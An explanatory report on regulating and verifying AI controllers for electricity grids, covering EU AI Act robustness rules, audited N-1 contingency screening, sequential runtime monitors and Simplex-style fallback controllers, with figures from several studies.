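According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within them or in their environment, and must resist manipulation by unauthorised parties.

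The requirements of Article 15 correspond fairly well to the tests of a grid controller. Resilience to faults in the environment calls for sample-space attacks, the clause on inputs designed to make a model err covers observation attacks, and consistent performance over the system's life involves distribution shift. But the article sets no maximum failure rate or perturbation set. It provides for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

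For electricity infrastructure, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the original date of 2 August 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The new date covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. AI systems that are high-risk because they form part of certain regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

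Not every grid controller will count as high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component either is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that switches transmission lines to prevent overloads probably qualifies, while one that lowers a single building's electricity bill probably does not. A feeder controller sold to reduce losses is harder to classify, because the same set-points also keep the voltage within its limits.

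The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from draft guidelines, but none is a closed-loop grid controller. It classifies anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown as high-risk. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk are demand forecasts, precautionary outage warnings and anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. The last of these seems hard to separate from the high-risk example. The Commission says the examples are non-exhaustive and may change.

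Controllers in service before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Any retraining invalidates the old statistical certificate, but a developer could argue that new weights in the same network are not a significant change in design under the rules.

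A developer who meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but still needs separate evidence for the robustness part.

### The TAIGR programme

In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory has started a voluntary programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience, or TAIGR. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, describes it as modelled on CyTRICS, a Department of Energy programme that tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. At a workshop in early 2025, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of AI tools for the grid. The laboratory and its industry partners then launched AMARANTH, a department-funded project on AI safety and resilience. As of August 2025, TAIGR's working groups had yet to develop the test procedures, so the programme offered no standard for judging a controller.

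The laboratory can contribute a full-scale test grid that operates at up to 138 kilovolts. Tests on real equipment would reveal errors in the simulator's device models, but they run in real time, so testing 1,000 days one after another would take almost three years. The physical grid therefore can't replace the sampled test, but it could replay one critical hour from each of the 40 failures found on the feeder. This would take 40 hours, plus setup time for each run, and would show which failures also occur on real equipment.

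## Renewing the certificate with data from operation

A tester who samples scenarios before deployment has to guess how far operating conditions will depart from them, and this guess sets the certificate's radius. The tester can instead sample from the operating distribution and compute a new certificate whenever conditions change. This method doesn't need a radius, but the tester has to determine whether the controller's decision was safe in each sampled case.

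*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this approach to N-1 security, where a simulator can supply the answer before the decision takes effect.

### A cheap score for every outage

A full N-1 check of the lines on PEGASE, a public test grid with 1,354 buses, takes about 1,750 AC power-flow calculations for a single operating point. Control-room operators therefore screen the outages with a faster calculation and run the full one only for those that look dangerous.

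Manoharan's score for an outage is the worst overload that a linear estimate predicts. For example, if a line carrying 60 megawatts fails and 40% of its flow shifts to a neighbour already carrying 70 megawatts, the neighbour then carries 94 megawatts, or 104% of its 90-megawatt limit. Shares like this 40%, called line outage distribution factors, come from a linear approximation, so the score can be badly wrong when the grid is under stress. Conventional screening doesn't reveal such errors, because nobody checks the outages it skips.

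### The audit

Audited Selective Verification repeats the following steps for each operating point:

1. Compute the score of every outage.

2. Pick some outages at random, regardless of their scores, and solve the full AC power flow for each. This is the audit.

3. Starting with a low threshold, count the audited outages that score below it and the overloads they cause. If the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the violation rate is within the budget, accept the threshold and try the next higher one. Stop at the first threshold that fails.

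4. Solve the full power flow for every outage above the last accepted threshold, and skip the rest.

The budget is the highest violation rate the operator accepts among the outages below the threshold. Manoharan mostly uses a budget of 15%, with 90% confidence. The table gives an illustrative case with 268 possible outages and an audit of 54.

| Outages below the threshold | Audited | Overloads found | Upper bound | Result |
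|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 10.9% | Accepted |
| 150 | 30 | 0 | 7.4% | Accepted |
| 200 | 40 | 1 | 9.4% | Accepted |
| 230 | 46 | 4 | 16.6% | Rejected |

The operator uses the threshold with 200 outages below it and 68 above. The audit already included 14 of the 68, so 54 more need a full calculation. Counting the 40 audited outages below the threshold, the operator solves 108 in total and skips 160. The 15% budget covers all 200 outages below the threshold, but the violations could be concentrated among the 160 skipped ones, so the bound for those alone is 15% / 0.8, or 18.8%.

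The operator tests thresholds from lowest to highest and stops at the first failure. This removes the usual need to divide the error allowance among the thresholds. To accept any threshold that is too high, the operator would first have to accept the lowest one that is too high, and the chance of that error is at most 10%. Even with no overloads, it takes 15 audited outages to support a 15% budget, so a sequence that started with only the two or three lowest scores would fail its first test and end there.

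The guarantee holds under any distribution shift because the outages at one operating point form a fixed list and only the audit is random. It doesn't depend on which controller chose the operating point or whether past data contain anything like it. The score doesn't have to be accurate either. If many low-scoring outages cause overloads, the tests fail early and the operator solves more cases in full.

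### Why thresholds from past data failed

Manoharan compared this method with simpler ones on PEGASE and on the IEEE 118-bus and 300-bus grids, raising the load to stress each grid. One simpler method sets the threshold once, from past data. With this threshold and a 15% budget, violations reached 50% to 86% of the skipped outages on the 118-bus and PEGASE grids and stayed within the budget only on the 300-bus grid. Under stress, the same score corresponded to a much higher risk. On PEGASE, 97% of the outages that caused overloads in the stressed state had scores that predicted no overload.

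An obvious remedy is to adjust the threshold as results come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. On the feeder, the rule would adjust the conformal threshold on the safety score, which a new day should exceed with a probability of at most 1%. It works with a level a that starts at 1%, and the threshold is the score that a share a of the calibration days exceed. After each day, the tester replaces a with

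a + γ · (0.01 − e)

where e is 1 if the day's score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, each exceedance lowers a by 0.00495 and every other day raises it by 0.00005. Three exceedances in a row would push a below zero. The threshold then becomes infinite, so no day can exceed it, and it takes 97 days for a to return to zero.

For any sequence of days, the share of exceedances over T days differs from 1% by at most 199/T. After ten years, this bound is still 5.5 percentage points, so the guarantee is of little use for rare failures. It also relies on the infinite threshold, which sets no limit for the day but counts as a success in the average.

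In N-1 screening, skipping nothing is the equivalent of an infinite threshold. Suppose half of the lowest-scoring outages cause overloads. An operator who skips them at 30% of operating points and checks everything at the rest has an average violation rate of 15% per operating point, although half of the skipped outages cause overloads. Manoharan counts violations as a share of all skipped outages, so operating points with nothing skipped do not lower the rate. On PEGASE, the adaptive rule could not bring this rate below roughly 50%, because about half of even the lowest-scoring outages caused violations. The rule also needs the outcome of each case, which for a skipped outage requires the calculation that skipping was meant to avoid.

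A rule can achieve the right long-run average and still set the wrong threshold on a particular day. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that the two aims can conflict. Even if a tester used the exact threshold that 10% of days exceed, the number of exceedances over 10,000 independent days would vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. A method that has to keep the count closer to 1,000 must depart from the correct threshold, raising it after too many exceedances and lowering it after too few. Gui and colleagues show that the constraint causes essentially no extra error if the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of days. Under tighter limits, the errors on individual days add up faster. The rule with a constant γ imposes the tightest limit, so its threshold keeps fluctuating even when conditions never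 change.

### What the audit achieved and what it cost

The audited method stayed within the 15% budget on all three grids and avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. The table gives averages for single operating points.

| Grid | Outages | Share of all outages that violate | Share of skipped outages that violate | Share solved in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 118-bus | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
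| IEEE 300-bus | 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| PEGASE | 1,749 | 34% | 0.3% | 47% |

(Manoharan gives the last figure for PEGASE as 23% in one place, but 47% fits the stated range of savings.)

The 300-bus grid is an easy test, because an operator who skipped every outage there would have had a violation rate of only 4%. The share of outages checked on each grid is close to the share that violate plus a 20% audit of the rest, which gives 70%, 23% and 47%. The method therefore saves the most checks when few outages are dangerous. A better score could save few additional checks unless the audit also shrank, and Manoharan set the audit's minimum size at 20%.

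On PEGASE, a conventional screen skipped 99% of the outages, and 33.5% of the skipped outages caused overloads. That is almost the same as the rate among all outages, so the screen's score was no better than chance. Adding a 10% safety margin did not help. Fully solving the 47% of outages with the highest scores lowered the rate to 6.8%, while the audited method reached 1.1% with the same number of calculations. Without an audit, the operator would not have known that solving 47% was enough.

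Manoharan also tested whether the stated confidence holds. In windows of about 1,000 outages, the method exceeded the budget in 5.8% of cases on the 118-bus grid and never on the other two grids. The permitted rate was 10%. The windows were drawn at random from one pool of solved outages, so the test checks the sampling calculation but not how the method performs in new grid conditions.

A stricter budget requires a larger audit. In the experiments, the audit size was chosen from eight options after the results were known, so the error allowance had to be divided by eight. If the audit finds no overloads, a 15% budget then requires auditing 27 outages and a 5% budget requires 86. A typical operating point on the 118-bus grid has only about 64 outages that cause no overload, so the method had to solve every outage to meet the 5% budget. On the 300-bus grid and PEGASE, the 5% budget raised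 the share of outages solved in full to 37% and 53%.

The audit reduces the time for a full check of the 300-bus grid from about 3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. This matters little for a single decision, because a controller in Grid2Op acts every five minutes. It matters more on larger grids, or when a controller compares many candidate actions. Checking 100 candidates on the 300-bus grid would take about five minutes with full checks and 80 seconds with the audit.

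### A shift caused by the controller

Most of these experiments changed the load, but one tested controller-induced shift by keeping the loads the same and replacing the controller on a heavily loaded version of the 300-bus grid. The old rule divided generation proportionally among the power stations. The new controller was an optimisation program that minimised cost within line limits but did not account for what would happen after an outage. Switching to it raised the share of outages that cause overloads from 30% to 61%.

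A threshold calibrated under the old rule then led to violations in 16.6% of skipped outages, slightly above the 15% budget. With the audited method, the rate was 4.3%, but the operator had to solve 84% of the cases in full, compared with 54% for the old threshold. Under a strong shift, the method stays within its budget mainly by skipping far fewer cases.

### What the audited bound leaves out

N-1 security allows no violations. In the example with 268 outages, up to 30 of the 200 below the threshold could cause an overload, and the operator wouldn't know which. A 1% overload also counts the same in the rate as one that starts a cascade. Manoharan presents the method as a screening tool, not a replacement for a full check where the rules require one, and suggests always solving the most consequential outages in full.

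The 90% confidence applies to each operating point separately. A day of five-minute steps has 288 operating points, so the budget could fail at about 29 of them without violating the guarantee. To cover the whole day with 90% confidence, the operator has to divide the 10% error allowance by 288, which raises the minimum audit for a 15% budget from 15 outages to 50.

The certificate also covers only thermal limits, not voltage, and it excludes outages that split the grid, which were about 5% of the total on the 300-bus grid. It assumes that the AC power flow model is accurate, so no audit could reveal an unmodelled loss of solar output like the one at Odessa. Nobody has yet tested the method with a trained AI controller. Manoharan leaves this to future work, although the calculation would be the same because it depends only on the operating point that the controller proposes.

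### When only the real grid can show a failure

Auditing suits N-1 screening because the outages are hypothetical. The operator knows the present state of the grid and the list of possible outages, and can calculate the effect of each one before acting, without waiting for a line to fail.

The feeder's daily failure rate is harder to audit because nobody knows tomorrow's load and clouds. The operator can only wait and see whether the voltage leaves its limits. Collecting 1,000 days without a failure takes almost three years, during which residents may add solar panels. Any failure in the sample has already affected customers. A utility with the same controller on 500 feeders would collect 1,000 feeder-days in two days, but these would not be independent because the feeders would share two days of weather.

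Replaying recent days in the simulator is faster and covers load and weather up to yesterday. However, only measurements from the real feeder can show whether an inverter behaves differently from its model.

### Betting against a certificate

Operators can use such measurements without waiting for a full new sample. A sequential test lets them check the certificate every day and raise an alarm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough.

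One such test bets against the certificate. On the feeder, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets each day that the controller will fail, at odds that would be fair if the failure probability were 0.3%. Suppose the stake is the best one for a failure probability of 6%. Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 0.06/0.003, or 20, and each day without a failure multiplies it by 0.94/0.997, or 0.943. The tester raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. If the failure probability is at most 0.3% every day, whatever happened on the days before, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

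If a factory closes and the failure rate rises to 6%, a bet that starts on the same day will usually raise the alarm at the second failure, after about a month. But a bet that has already run for a year without failures has almost no wealth left to grow. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by keeping part of the wealth in reserve and using it to start new bets at intervals.

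Their monitor can also find evidence of a problem before a failure occurs. It checks a supermartingale certificate, a function of the system's state whose expected value falls by at least a stated amount at each step. Such a function can be used to prove, for example, that a system with random disturbances will reach a target or is unlikely to enter an unsafe region. The proof depends on a model of the system, so the monitor checks whether the function falls as required in the real system. A single rise may be due to chance, but repeated rises increase the wealth. The stake depends on past results, and one version gives more weight to results from similar states.

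Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated control problems, none of them a power grid. The closest to a grid application was a building whose heating became less effective. When the heating lost 12% of its effect, the version of the monitor that weights similar states raised the alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. With an 8% loss, it again raised the alarm in every run, but after a median of 3,043 observations. At one observation every five minutes, these delays would be about two and a half days and ten and a half days. Versions that ignored similarity between states never raised the alarm in either case.

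The certificate can stop holding without the monitor raising an alarm. In another test, the researchers weakened a controller's response by 5%, which violated the certificate at every step, yet each version of the monitor missed the change in more than half of the runs. When they weakened the response by 20%, every version detected the change in every run. An alarm shows only that the certificate's assumptions no longer hold, which may happen long before any limit is violated. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the question of how to respond to an alarm for future work.

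### Handing over to a conventional controller

One possible response is to switch to a simpler controller. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a switching rule hands control to a verified baseline controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the safety checks permit.

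The safety argument then depends on the switching rule and the baseline, so in principle developers could retrain the neural network without a new certificate. According to the draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), no one had previously stated the exact conditions for this, and a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) built such a system for the voltage of a solar inverter. A neural network normally controls the voltage, and a droop controller is the baseline. A barrier certificate identifies states from which the droop controller can keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the switching rule predicts the certificate's value one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If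 the result is zero or negative, the droop controller takes over.

With the inverter connected to the main grid, the neural network settled the voltage in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the droop controller. To test the switch, Damare and colleagues used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The switch came when the voltage was only 0.46% below its limit, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before it would have passed it. This timing avoids giving up the neural network's faster response too early, but it leaves little room for error. The mathematical model behind the switching rule differed from a detailed simulator by at most 0.21%, and a larger error on real equipment could make the switch too late.

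A fallback also has to be safe when it takes over. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each proposed action one step ahead in Grid2Op and takes no action instead if a line would exceed 98% of its limit. After forced line outages on the 14-bus grid, this check raised average survival from 50 to 158 steps out of 200. But the average peak loading was still 114%, because doing nothing after an outage can also leave a line overloaded. With the same check, a controller trained to choose among broader actions survived all 200 steps. The evidence is thin, with only 20 short runs in an unfinished preprint. On a larger grid without forced outages, the controller without the check also survived every run.

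Switching to a droop rule would not correct the feeder's midday overvoltage either, so the fallback would need permission to curtail solar output.

A safety filter keeps the existing controller and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch*, designed one for direct-current microgrids, where a command can be safe once completed but unsafe while devices carry it out. For example, a command might move 0.1 megawatts of supply from a battery to a generator. In their model, the battery has a response time constant of 1 second and the generator 5 seconds. If nothing else reacts, the energy shortfall during the switch adds up to 0.4 megajoules. The microgrid's main capacitor stores only 0.27 megajoules, so the voltage would collapse before the generator caught up.

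Every 0.1 seconds, the filter searches for commands that keep the voltage and the energy storage within their limits while staying as close as possible to the original commands. In four simulated stress cases, the voltage broke its limit within 0.2 seconds without the filter and stayed within about 2% of nominal with it. The filter can shed load, so protecting the voltage can mean cutting off some customers.
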